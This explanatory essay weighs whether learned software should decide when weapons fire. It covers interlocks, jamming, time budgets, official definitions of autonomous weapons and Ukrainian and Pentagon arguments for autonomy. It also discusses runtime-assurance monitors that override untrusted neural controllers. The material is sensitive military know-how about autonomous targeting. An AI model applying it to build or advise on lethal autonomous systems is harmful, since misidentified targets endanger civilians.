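# Whether keeping machine learning out of the firing decision defeats its purpose under jamming and time pressure

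## What it means to keep a learned component out of the firing decision

Many weapons now carry a learned component, meaning software trained on data, such as a neural network that recognises vehicles in camera images. Some engineers would let this software find, classify and track targets but have a person, or a few simple rules fixed in advance, decide whether the weapon may fire. Critics reply that machine learning is most useful in that decision, because jamming cuts the radio link to the person and an incoming missile leaves only seconds to act.

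### The steps of an attack

A small drone carrying an explosive charge searches a road for armoured vehicles. Its software must first detect an object, then classify it as a tank, a lorry or a family car, and track it as it moves. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a think-tank study based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and drone makers, calls these tasks together automatic target recognition. Much of the machine learning in such a drone is used for them. The makers of ZIR, a Ukrainian kit in the study, trained its network to recognise infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, artillery and tanks, among other things.

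The next step is target selection, the choice of one object to attack from those the sensors detect. A learned component can rank the candidates or propose one. A person or a machine must then approve the attack. This approval is the engagement decision, the choice to use force on a particular target now, and it is the step in dispute. A learned component could make that decision too, if the designers let its output count as approval.

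After approval, the gun fires or the missile leaves its launcher. A one-way drone is already in the air, so its "firing" is the moment it commits to the strike. Terminal guidance then steers the weapon over the last stretch to the target already selected. Learned components are common here because the software must keep tracking a moving vehicle in a poor picture. There may be a chance to abort until the last moment. An operator can order this if the link still works, or a learned component on board can trigger it, for instance when the object in view stops looking like a tank. Software that can only abort an attack raises few of the worries in this dispute, because its mistakes cannot start an attack.

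Armed forces divide the process more finely. The international lawyer Aurel Sari describes NATO's targeting procedure in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026). Staff officers screen candidate targets on political, operational, intelligence and legal grounds, put those that pass on successive lists, and leave a final identification to the crew just before the attack. For unexpected targets, they apply the same criteria in a shorter, less formal process. Sari concludes that selection has many stages, and expects weapons to carry out only the last part, such as matching an object to a profile that people wrote earlier. A drone that picks which tank to attack therefore still acts within a choice that somebody made before launch. Much of the argument is about how much that earlier choice settles.

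### Interlocks and confinement

An interlock is a device, rule or required human act without which a machine cannot do something dangerous. For example, the door switch on a microwave oven keeps the oven from running while the door is open. In a weapon, an interlock is whatever must be in place before the weapon can fire.

Confinement is a design built around interlocks. The learned component can recommend a target or steer towards one, but it cannot cause firing by itself. The weapon fires only when the component outputs a request to fire and the interlock permits it. This works only if the interlock depends on something other than the learned component's output. A rule such as "fire if the network is more than 95 per cent confident" does not confine the weapon, even though it is simple and anyone can test it, because the network supplies the confidence figure and can therefore cause firing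 by itself.

Three kinds of interlock recur in the debate. The first is operator consent over a live link. The weapon sends its picture to a human operator, who looks at it, approves that particular attack and sends the command back. If the link is lost, the operator cannot consent and the weapon does not attack.

Another way is to get the operator's consent before the link is lost. The operator marks the target while the picture is still good, and the weapon then completes the attack without further help. Ukrainian forces call a version of this last-mile navigation. CSIS describes it as software taking over the final approach once the target is in visual range and the operator has confirmed it. But the scene can change after the operator consents. A bus may pull up beside the marked tank, and the tracking software may switch to it. The learned component has then in effect chosen a target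 that the operator did not approve.

The remaining kind of interlock is the fixed check, which the weapon computes on board using simple, testable rules that give the same output for the same input. Such a rule might require the weapon to be inside a permitted area and within permitted hours, or the object to be moving faster than any civilian aircraft would at that height. People write the rules and set the limits beforehand, and no one takes part at the moment of firing. Designers can also combine interlocks, such as by requiring both an operator's mark and a check that the marked object lies in the permitted area.

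Sari observes that some of the software that targeting staffs now use leaves the human decision substantively open, while in other cases it may reduce the operator's role to confirmation. An operator who sees only a red box drawn by a network, and has two seconds to press a button, still meets the definition of consent. Whether the operator adds much protection depends on what else is on the screen and how long there is to look at it.

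### Jamming and the time budget

A radio receiver picks up everything that arrives on its frequency, so a jammer can flood that frequency with powerful noise until the receiver can no longer pick out the operator's signal. Whether this works depends largely on distance, because in open air a signal's strength falls with the square of the distance. A drone on its way to a target moves away from its operator and towards any jammer protecting the target, so the operator's signal weakens while the jammer's noise gets stronger. CSIS reports that Russian units place portable jammers around valuable equipment, each covering a radius of roughly 200 to 300 metres, and use larger installations to disrupt much wider areas. Hills, buildings and a side's own jammers can also break the link.

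Jamming tends to break the link near the end of the flight, when an operator would want to confirm the target. This most affects consent given over a live link. Consent given earlier still works if the operator can mark the target from outside the jammer's range. Fixed checks need no link to a person, but jamming can also corrupt satellite navigation, and a rule about position is only as reliable as the weapon's position measurement.

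Time is shortest in point defence, the protection of one ship, base or vehicle with a short-range weapon. The time budget runs from detecting a threat to the last moment at which firing can still stop it. If the sensors detect a missile at distance R, it flies at speed v, and the defender must fire before it comes within distance r, the budget is (R − r)/v. With invented but plausible figures of 12 kilometres for R, 1.5 kilometres for r and 300 metres per second for v, the budget is 35 seconds. At 900 metres per second, it is less than 12 seconds. Detection, classification and aiming use part of this time, and human approval has to fit into the rest. A remote operator also loses time to signal delay. CSIS mention delays of two to three seconds for small piloted drones.

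Jamming and short time budgets are different problems. Jamming may cut a drone off from its operator while there are still minutes left to decide. A ship's gun crew may sit beside the weapon, with a perfect cable connection to it, and still have no time to respond.

### Semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) describes the US Department of Defense's definition of an autonomous weapon system, in Directive 3000.09 (DoD, 2023), as the most commonly cited. Such a system, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous system engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A specific group means something like one particular formation of enemy tanks, not a model of tank or tanks in general. The system's software may still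 find, track and prioritise targets, time the shot and home in on the target.

DoD counts operator-supervised weapons as autonomous. A person watches these weapons and can stop an engagement, but the weapon needs no approval to begin one. Under the definition above, the power to stop the weapon is not an interlock. If jamming, distraction or lack of time keeps the person from responding, a weapon that needs consent holds its fire, while one that only allows a veto goes ahead. Many writers express the same division by placing a human "in", "on" or "out of" the decision loop, but the boundaries between these labels are not sharp. The reference entry *Warfare* (2026) considers a sentry gun that engages anything moving in its sector and that a commander can switch off, and concludes that the difference between "on" and "out of" is generally one of degree.

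The meaning of "autonomous" remains disputed, partly because "select" is ambiguous. Sari asks who selected the target when an operator orders a weapon to find vehicles of a certain type and the weapon finds one. If selection includes the operator's choice of a category, no weapon selects entirely by itself, while a narrower reading that counts only finding the particular vehicle leaves out the operator's part. Sari would base the definition mainly on how the operator and the system divide the work.

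The American wording has a similar gap. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. It is unclear whether the original approval allows the swarm to hunt them down one by one, or whether the swarm would still be a semi-autonomous weapon if it did.

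A drone capable of autonomous operation can also be used as a semi-autonomous weapon. For example, Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as able to carry out a whole mission under a supervising operator. Yet its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must still make the final decision to engage or abort, according to Just Security. A White House memorandum in 2026 ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days.

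Philosophers complain that the usual definition of an autonomous weapon is too broad. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, point out that it covers landmines and missiles that home in on radar, which armies have used for decades. It also covers Phalanx, a naval gun in service since 1980. Narrower definitions exclude too much. Britain's defence ministry once reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and could then declare that it had no such weapons and planned none. Lundgren and Wood settle for a broad base definition to which users add the details they need.

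Diplomats have had the same trouble. A group of government experts has worked for years on lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on especially harmful arms. Its December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), provisionally described such a weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. The group's chair told a UN preparatory committee that it adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) announced that the convention's 128 states parties had agreed on the basic elements of a definition. The text is not binding, and the head of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots complains in Asharq Al-Awsat's *States Reach Agreement at Autonomous Weapons Talks in Geneva* that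 it was substantially diluted in the last hours of talks. The agreed wording covers weapons that can engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life". Lundgren and Wood still find this too broad, since debris from a missile that a defensive system shoots down can kill people on the ground.

These official definitions sort weapons by whether a person picks the target, whereas confinement depends on whether learned software can cause firing on its own. A landmine is autonomous in the American sense but contains no learned component. A gun that uses a neural network only to point out candidates, and fires on fixed checks alone, is both autonomous and confined. A drone whose operator marked a tank is semi-autonomous even if a neural network flies it for the last kilometre.

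### Why engineers want confinement

The engineering reason is that testing can rarely rule out an error that is both rare and grave. If a network mistakes a bus for a tank with probability p in each attack, the chance that n independent trials show no such mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below p, testers need that chance to be under 5 per cent, which takes about 3/p trials without a mistake. That means about 3,000 trials for a rate of one in a thousand, and about 300,000 for one in 100,000.

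Those trials are good evidence only if they resemble the battlefield, and an enemy tries to make the battlefield different. CSIS reports that target recognition does well in controlled settings but worse in real war, where it meets fog, snow, inflatable tanks and camouflage. Ukrainian engineers often retrain their models to keep them useful, but each retraining produces a somewhat different component, for which the earlier trials are weaker evidence. Lundgren and Wood think that a system with a component that keeps learning during use almost certainly could not pass the testing a weapon needs before an army may lawfully field it.

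A fixed check is small enough to examine completely. Four yes-or-no conditions have 16 combinations, which an engineer can check by hand in minutes. A rule that compares one 16-bit measurement with a limit has 65,536 possible inputs, which a computer can test almost instantly. The number of possible 100-by-100-pixel images with 256 shades of grey has more than 24,000 digits, so nobody can test a trained network on all of them. The network also has no short list of rules that an engineer could read instead.

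Exhaustive examination proves that the check computes its rule correctly, but not that the rule suits the situation. A rule about position will allow an attack on an ambulance inside the permitted area and stop one on a tank a hundred metres outside it. If the network has mistaken the ambulance for a target, the result is a wrongful engagement, an attack that should not have happened. The tank case is a false block, in which an interlock stops an attack that should have gone ahead. DoD accepts that both kinds of error matter. In its definition of failure, it calls for reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while the weapon still does its job, and it rejects seeking the lowest possible risk by never engaging at all.

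## The case that the firing decision is where machine learning earns its place

If a weapon fails to fire when it should, its users can lose a position, a ship or a crew. Some officials and arms makers expect this to happen too often with weapons that wait for permission to fire, and want learned software to make the engagement decision. Two of the best known are Mykhailo Fedorov, who ran Ukraine's digital ministry from 2019 and its defence ministry for six months in 2026, and Yaroslav Azhnyuk, a Ukrainian who heads The Fourth Law, a company that sells guidance software for drones. Senior Pentagon officials make a similar argument about weapons that shoot down drones and missiles.

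They give their reasons piecemeal, mostly in interviews. Joined into one argument, the reasons are these:

1. The enemy will cut the link between a weapon and its operator.
2. Trained operators are scarce, and the enemy hunts them.
3. Attacks come in numbers that no crew can approve one by one.
4. An enemy that lets its machines decide will act faster, and will not wait for a side that does not.
5. Fixed checks cannot take the operator's place, because whether to fire often depends on what an object is, and only a person or a learned component can tell.
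6. So a weapon that must ask permission fails when its side needs it most, and a learned component should decide instead.

People who hold this view often discuss links, operators, numbers and speed, but seldom fixed rules. Yet a simple onboard rule also needs no link or crew. Unless they claim that such rules are inadequate, their argument supports automatic weapons in general rather than machine learning in particular.

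### Cut links and hunted operators

Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer, served for six months with a Ukrainian team flying first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by live video. He came away disillusioned. Trench Art's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026) quotes him as calling standard models "highly susceptible" to jamming.

A link can also fail with no jammer nearby. In Latent Space's *The Autonomous Drone Tech Stack & Economics of Drones*, a podcast recorded in April 2026, Azhnyuk says many Ukrainian strikes now happen 30 to 40 kilometres from the operator, and the ground blocks the signal when the drone descends. Over flat ground, radio reaches roughly 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂) kilometres, where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the two antennas in metres. If the operator's antenna is three metres up, a drone 35 kilometres away loses contact once it drops below about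 46 metres.

An optical fibre that unspools behind the drone avoids jamming and maintains the video feed. But Azhnyuk says 20 kilometres of fibre add about three kilograms, and the price rose from $4 to $32 a kilometre in early 2026 because data centres were buying up the supply. At that price, 20 kilometres cost $640, more than the $400 to $500 he says a drone costs.

Fedorov's priority in September 2025 was to ensure that "when we have no connection, we can still lead the drone to the target", he told Macaulay (2025) in *Face to Face with Mykhailo Fedorov*. He expected "automated missions" to come next. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote Directive 3000.09, tells Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that finishing an attack without a link is an "absolute necessity" for armies facing heavy jamming. A drone that needs no pilot doesn't depend on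 a link to one, which is why IEEE Spectrum's *How autonomous drone warfare is emerging in Ukraine* (2026) presents autonomy as the solution Ukrainian engineers settled on as early as 2023.

Pilots are hard to replace. Azhnyuk says a pilot needs a couple of months of training and may then spend half an hour flying to a single target. Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* gives the usual estimate that Russia has roughly three times Ukraine's manpower. Russia has also reportedly formed a unit, Rubicon, to find and attack drone operators. In RBC-Ukraine's *AI will remove drone operators from battlefield*, from July 2025, Fedorov plans to let operators fly front-line drones from any city in the country and eventually to add autonomy, though he concedes that full autonomy may be years away. Flying from a distant city protects the pilot but leaves the radio link near the front exposed, so the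 shortage of operators and the weakness of links make each other worse.

Azhnyuk wants soldiers to need only a smartphone. A soldier would mark where the enemy is, and a bomber drone would fly there, find targets, bomb them, film the damage and return. He has said that full autonomy could multiply Ukraine's FPV forces "by a factor of 100". Swarmer, a Ukrainian firm whose software coordinates groups of drones, aims to replace all drone operators, according to a quotation in *Drone warfare in Ukraine* (Kryzhanivska, 2026).

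### Numbers and speed

Drone and missile defences may have too few people to approve each shot, even if those people sit beside the weapon. Lieutenant General Sean Gainey, head of the US Army's Space and Missile Defense Command, warned in August 2025 that drone swarms would soon be large enough to overwhelm current defences. He wanted a system that identifies a threat and can then "auto-select the right interceptor or non-kinetic capability", such as a jammer. Defense One's *Drone defenses will need to act first, ask later, commander says* reports that future defences must be trustworthy enough to destroy drones and missiles without involving a human. The phrase "act first, ask later" is the headline writer's, and Gainey's quoted words are about choosing an interceptor, which is not quite the same as deciding whether to fire. Gainey also gave more sensors, intelligence and people priority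 over AI.

Pirate Wires (2026) recounts a scenario from Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, in which hundreds of drones descend at night on a base where everyone is asleep. If 300 arrived within five minutes, one person approving every shot would have one second for each drone. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports another of his scenarios, a hypersonic missile that leaves 90 seconds to respond. Michael used these cases to press Anthropic, whose terms barred its AI from fully autonomous weapons. The company replied that today's leading AI systems are not reliable enough for such weapons.

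Unlike the argument about numbers, the argument about speed applies even where a person has the time and the link to approve an attack. Azhnyuk imagines an enemy that becomes a thousand times faster by letting AI choose targets across the whole battlefield. The other side must then catch up, he says, and its thinking about safety "should not slow you down". Danylo Tsvok, who leads the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, likewise says in Associated Press' *Ukraine bets on battlefield AI as the race for weapons autonomy intensifies*: "We need to be faster than the enemy in decision-making." Some opponents accept that this pressure exists. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, fears that battlefield incentives will end human targeting completely.

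Fedorov compares autonomous weapons to nuclear ones. In the spring of 2026, while he was still minister, he told Kramer in *Enter the killer robots* that countries that have them "will be protected". CSIS notes that Ukraine has no official definition of autonomy and that its military uses "autonomous systems" interchangeably with "unmanned systems", so such praise may include drones that a person flies. But Fedorov was more specific in July 2026, when he described a drone, tested in strikes on occupied Crimea, that chooses its targets with no radio connection to a pilot.

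### Why a simple rule might not do

Suppose a drone has lost its link and a fixed rule decides whether it may attack. A rule about position or speed cannot tell a tank from a bus parked in the same field. Horowitz describes a weapon that flies to an area and runs each image through a classifier until it finds a Russian tank. The whole value of this weapon depends on the classifier. Michael makes a similar point about missile defence, where he would use AI to tell a decoy from a warhead and pick the interceptor.

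A defender of fixed checks can answer that the network may still recognise the tank, while the check only confirms that the attack is inside the permitted area. But if that area is narrow, the check will often block attacks it should allow, and if it is wide, the check will approve nearly every request and in effect leave the firing decision to the network.

The same complaint applies to operator consent. In UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, calls keeping a human in the loop "a nonsensical argument" because the operator is almost always under pressure to defer to the machine's speed and authority. Azhnyuk describes command software that might offer 1,027 targets and ask an officer to press OK. If approval works like that, removing it takes away little human control.

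Azhnyuk also argues that a fully autonomous drone still acts on a human decision, made at launch. He compares it to artillery, where nobody stops a shell 500 metres short of the target to ask whether to go on. The comparison is only partly apt, because gunners choose where a shell will land, whereas his drone selects its own target within the area it searches.

### The strong claim and the weak claim

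People who say that machine learning belongs in the firing decision may mean that it has little military value unless it makes that decision. Or they may be making the weaker claim that it is useful in other tasks too, but most valuable in this one.

The strong claim is that learned software adds almost no military value to a weapon if it finds, tracks and steers but an interlock controls firing, and adds a lot if it may also decide to fire. The weak claim is only that letting the software decide to fire adds more value than letting it find, track and steer.

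The weak claim requires only that at least one of the four pressures on operators (lost links, scarce crews, large numbers, a faster enemy) is common and damaging, and that fixed checks cannot compensate for it. One pressure can be enough in a given attack, such as a cut link in a drone strike or large numbers at a base. The strong claim requires these pressures in nearly every attack that matters. It also requires a premise missing from the list, that recognising, tracking and steering are worth little by themselves.

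The best-known advocates of using machine learning in the firing decision do not consistently hold the strong claim, that its other uses are worthless. Azhnyuk credits terminal guidance alone, after a pilot has picked the target, with raising one brigade's success rate from 20 to 71 per cent. Fedorov named a tool for locking on to part of a target among his three favourite AI innovations. Tsvok says that Ukraine's aim is "not about reaching 100% autonomy". Fedorov comes nearest to the strong claim when he says that only autonomous weapons can ensure the world's security, but he does not say there that other uses of machine learning are worthless. Most of what these people say supports the weak claim.

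Azhnyuk estimates that full autonomy makes an FPV drone 10,000 times more capable, because 100 times as many people can use it, missions succeed ten times as often, and each drone does ten times as much by returning to fly again. These are rough guesses, and the tenfold rise in success is hard to reconcile with his other figures. It would require that at most one mission in ten succeeded before, but the brigade's success rate was 20 per cent, which could rise at most fivefold. The estimate also does not isolate the effect of automating the engagement decision. More people can use the drone mainly because it takes off and navigates without a trained pilot, and it can return to base even if a person approves the bombing.

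His scale of drone autonomy has a similar problem. Its levels are, in order, terminal guidance, autonomous bombing, "target detection and engagement decision", navigation, and take-off and landing. Because detection and the decision to attack share a level, the scale has no place for a drone that finds targets but cannot approve an attack on them. The strong and weak claims differ on the value of that drone, V₁.

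### Sparing one's own soldiers

Fedorov also makes a moral case, and he makes it more often than the military one. "Robots and drones should be doing the fighting wherever possible," he says in *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* (Kramer, 2026), because this preserves soldiers' lives. He thinks sensors, drones and machine guns on automatic turrets could replace most front-line infantry. In autumn 2026 he announced an "Army of Robots", cheap, roughly human-shaped machines that would carry ammunition, pull out the wounded, clear mines and hold positions. He is aiming for $10,000 to $20,000 each, according to *Ukraine's former defense minister, dismissed suddenly, has announced Army of Robots* (Mukhina, 2026).

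President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has made the same appeal. 404 Media reports that ground robots carried out 22,000 front-line missions in three months, and that he counted each as a time a machine went into danger instead of a soldier. But the missions included supply runs and medical evacuations, which don't require a robot to decide whether to shoot. Remote control can also keep soldiers out of a trench, so the moral argument supports letting a machine decide to fire only where remote control is not enough. If jamming cuts off a turret guarding a trench at night, the turret must either hold its fire or decide for itself, and if it holds its fire, the army may have to send people back.

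Other moral arguments concern the people weapons harm. Azhnyuk predicts that within five to ten years it will be "immoral to use weapons without AI", because such weapons will cause more unintended harm. He says that mortar fire can miss by hundreds of metres and that drones are far more precise. Horowitz finds the ethical objections unpersuasive if a system hits the intended target more reliably than a tired 18-year-old and a human remains responsible for its use. However, the comparison with mortars concerns only how precisely a weapon is steered, which is a separate skill from choosing the right target.

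Azhnyuk puts survival before all of this. He says that someone facing a wolf in a forest deals with the wolf first and consults Greenpeace later, and that a dead person cannot think about the ethics of war.

### What the advocates have to sell

Azhnyuk's companies sell cameras and autonomy modules to more than 200 Ukrainian drone makers, and complete drones to the armed forces. The Fourth Law's public roadmap includes a product stage called "Autonomous Search and Destroy", according to the newsletter Ukraine's Arms Monitor. Foreign investment in Ukrainian defence technology has passed $100 million a year, according to DroneXL (2026). Fedorov has sought such investment, telling investors that defence will be "market number one". After his dismissal, he said that if he went into business he might join a firm working on lasers, combat robots, cheap missiles or the drone tested in Crimea.

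Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the think tank CSIS, suspects that marketing drives much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones. "War's also a business," she told the Kyiv Independent. The developers' financial interest is a reason to treat their performance figures with caution, but it does not make their argument wrong, and they know things about these systems that outsiders do not. The industry is also divided. Andriy Chulyk, whose company Sine Engineering sells drone guidance modules, says it is not pursuing full autonomy, and points out that Tesla has spent ten years on self-driving cars without making one that a person can be sure of.

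### What would have to be true

For the weak claim to hold, most of the following would have to be true:

- Links often fail before an operator can mark a target, and not only in the last seconds of an attack that the operator has already approved.
- The time needed to approve attacks, as distinct from the time needed to fly drones, limits how many attacks an army can make.
- In a mass attack, a crew cannot solve the problem by approving a whole group of incoming weapons at once.
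- An army that lets learned software decide gains more from speed than it loses through attacks on decoys, civilians and its own troops.
- Fixed checks, even well-designed ones, stop too many good attacks or let through too many bad ones.
- Learned components choose targets reliably enough in fog, in mud and against an enemy who is trying to fool them.

The strong claim would need all of these to hold in almost every kind of fighting. It would also need proof that a weapon gains little from learned software that recognises, tracks and steers towards targets but cannot decide to fire.

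## The case that fixed checks cost little and can run at machine speed

Jamming, short deadlines and large numbers of requests make it hard to rely on a human operator, but they mostly don't affect a fixed check. Jamming defeats an interlock only if the interlock needs the radio link, and a short deadline defeats one only if a person has to respond within seconds. A rule that the weapon computes on board needs neither the link nor a person's response, and it can test 300 requests to fire as easily as one. If this argument is right, these pressures justify replacing operator consent with rules, but not with a neural network.

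An ordinary processor can run a fixed check in far less than a millisecond, because the check only compares a few measurements with stored limits. A missile at 900 metres per second travels 90 centimetres in a millisecond, and 1.8 kilometres in the two seconds a person might take to decide. The weapon must also measure the positions and speeds used in the check, but it usually has to do that to aim anyway.

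The reply draws on runtime assurance, a branch of control engineering whose practitioners mostly write about aircraft, spacecraft and robots. Applying their results to the firing decision is an extension, and some results transfer better than others.

### An untrusted controller and a trusted fallback

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the method as a way to separate safety from performance. The primary controller, which may be a human pilot or a neural network, performs the task, and nobody has to prove it safe. A second, much simpler component can override it.

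The primary controller proposes a command, such as a turn. A monitor predicts where that command would take the machine and checks whether the result is inside a boundary. If it is, the command goes through unchanged. Otherwise, a trusted fallback, such as a hard stop or a pull-up, takes over until the danger has passed. The cycle repeats many times a second.

The boundary has to lie some way short of the accident. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour. It has not hit the wall, but no brakes can save it. A car that can brake at a metres per second squared will stop within a distance of d metres only if its speed v satisfies

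2ad − v² ≥ 0

If a vehicle can brake at 8 metres per second squared and a wall is 100 metres ahead, the highest speed from which it can stop in time is 40 metres per second, or 144 kilometres an hour. The monitor leaves the primary controller in charge until the vehicle reaches that speed, then brakes. For machines too complicated for such a formula, the monitor can simulate the fallback manoeuvre a few seconds ahead and check that it ends somewhere safe.

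The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, from the 1990s. Engineers first proposed it for trying out new controllers on critical machinery and updating control software while the machine ran (*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, 2025). A decision module switches between an advanced controller and a plain baseline controller. In the standard version, engineers certify only the baseline controller and the decision module beforehand (*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, 2017). Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues showed in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) that even the baseline need not be proved safe in advance if the machine checks the baseline's output during operation. In their case study of groups of F-16s, the design provably prevented collisions even though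 neural networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

In a weapon, the learned component's request to fire takes the place of the pilot's turn, and the fallback is to hold fire. Rules that only restrict firing cannot conflict with each other, because holding fire satisfies all of them. An aircraft's safety rules can conflict, as in a system Hobbs and colleagues describe that might have to cross a forbidden boundary to avoid hitting the ground.

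A fixed monitor also reduces the work needed after retraining. It does not depend on how the primary controller works, so engineers can change the controller without verifying the monitor again, and a more complex controller does not make the monitor harder to verify. Each retrained network still needs new tests.

The fallback, holding fire, is less dependable, though. It is a safe default for a drone over a road, but for a ship with a missile seconds away it may be more dangerous than firing, and then the weapon has no fallback that is safe in all circumstances.

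### Pulling fighters out of dives

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor radioed the student to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

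Auto GCAS predicts the aircraft's path, compares it with a stored map of the terrain and acts at the last moment. On the F-16 it always performs the same manoeuvre: it rolls the aircraft level, then pulls up at about five times the force of gravity. It contains no machine learning, according to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023). The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* describes it as a software update rather than expensive hardware, and estimates that it can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 deaths from flying a controllable aircraft into the ground. Such crashes account for three-quarters of all F-16 pilot deaths.

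Sources disagree on the number of rescues. *Auto GCAS*, a page by Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, lists 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014, while the laboratory's undated page lists one fewer of each. By April 2022 the Air Force Safety Center had also credited the system with saving three F-22s, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022). Lockheed accepts only one of the three, EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* reports. In one of the other two cases, over the Gulf of Mexico in 2016, the system only sounded a warning and the pilot pulled up unaided. A fair figure for April 2022 is therefore 13 to 15 aircraft.

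Air forces evidently think automatic ground collision avoidance is worthwhile. The F-16 version is still being expanded and upgraded, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026). The U.S. Navy will begin fitting the system to its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*. Israel is about to put it on its F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

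Pilots accepted the collision-avoidance system largely because it rarely interferes with their flying. Its designers ranked their requirements as do no harm, do not interfere and prevent collisions, in that order. In a 1995 study, test pilots flew at the ground from many angles and pulled up when they felt they must. From the results, the designers settled on a threshold of 1.5 seconds. With less time than that to spare, an alert pilot would already have pulled up, so an automatic pull-up would not annoy anyone. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off.

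Auto GCAS is good evidence that a fixed check can work within seconds on board a fast military aircraft without its users resenting it. But it overrules a person rather than a neural network. It also handles sensor failure in the opposite way from a weapon's interlock. If a sensor that Auto GCAS relies on has broken, the system does nothing and the pilot keeps control. A weapon's interlock has to block firing when its data are missing, because otherwise a broken sensor would let the network fire unchecked. Some sensor failures will therefore prevent the weapon from attacking.

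Jamming can cause the same kind of loss when it corrupts satellite navigation. Suppose a rule permits attacks only inside a square one kilometre on a side, and jamming causes errors of up to 200 metres in the weapon's estimate of the target's position. The estimate must then be at least 200 metres inside every edge to guarantee that the target is in the square. That leaves a square 600 metres on a side, or 36 per cent of the permitted area. If the error can reach 500 metres, no usable area is left. Other ways of finding position, such as matching the ground below to a stored map, can reduce this loss.

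### What a monitor costs a learned controller

Laboratory work comes closer to a learned component under a fixed check. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 small neural controllers in simulation. Some had to balance a pendulum, and others had to dock a spacecraft, in two or three dimensions, under a speed limit that tightened as it approached the other craft. The team then scored the controllers with the monitor on and with it off.

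The table gives the share of successful runs for one common training method and one type of Simplex monitor. Every controller trained with the monitor active, and in half the rows the controller also lost points whenever the monitor intervened.

| Task | Penalty in training | Success, monitor on | Success, monitor off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
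| Docking, 2D | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking, 2D | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking, 3D | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking, 3D | Yes | 89% | 92% |

The monitor lowered the success rate in only one row, by three percentage points. In another row, three-dimensional docking without the penalty, controllers succeeded slightly more often with the monitor on, but their average score fell from about −24 to −33. The score also counts things such as progress towards the target.

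The gaps in the two-dimensional task were large because some controllers had learned to rely on the monitor and did badly without it. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that training with a monitor always carries this risk, and that whether a controller becomes dependent is partly luck. Across all their experiments, the most consistent method was to train without a monitor while penalising rule violations. An army that followed this approach would add the check after training. If it instead trained its software behind a check and later removed the check, the weapon might perform worse than expected.

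*Learning When to Act* (2026) found a benefit from using a monitor together with a related training penalty. Its learned controllers had to keep a system stable while sending commands as rarely as possible. Without the monitor and penalty, the average time between commands fell by 21 per cent for a simulated quadrotor drone and by 46 per cent for a cart balancing a pole. Because the researchers removed the two together, the result does not isolate the monitor's effect. In a variant where the controller could not choose its own timing, the monitor overrode it on 80.6 per cent of steps in the pendulum task, leaving what was in effect a textbook controller with no learning in it.

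Results from aircraft support the same conclusion as those from pendulums. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a simulation in which a neural network flew an X-62, a modified F-16 that the US military uses for research, toward another aircraft until a safety filter turned it away. The same method can enforce a geofence, a boundary on a map much like the permitted area in a weapon's fixed check. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports flights of the real X-62 with a related filter, which blends the pilot's commands with a backup instead of switching abruptly. The flights completed all 14 test points, including some where the pilot deliberately pushed against the limits. A human flew those tests, although the aircraft can also fly under AI control.

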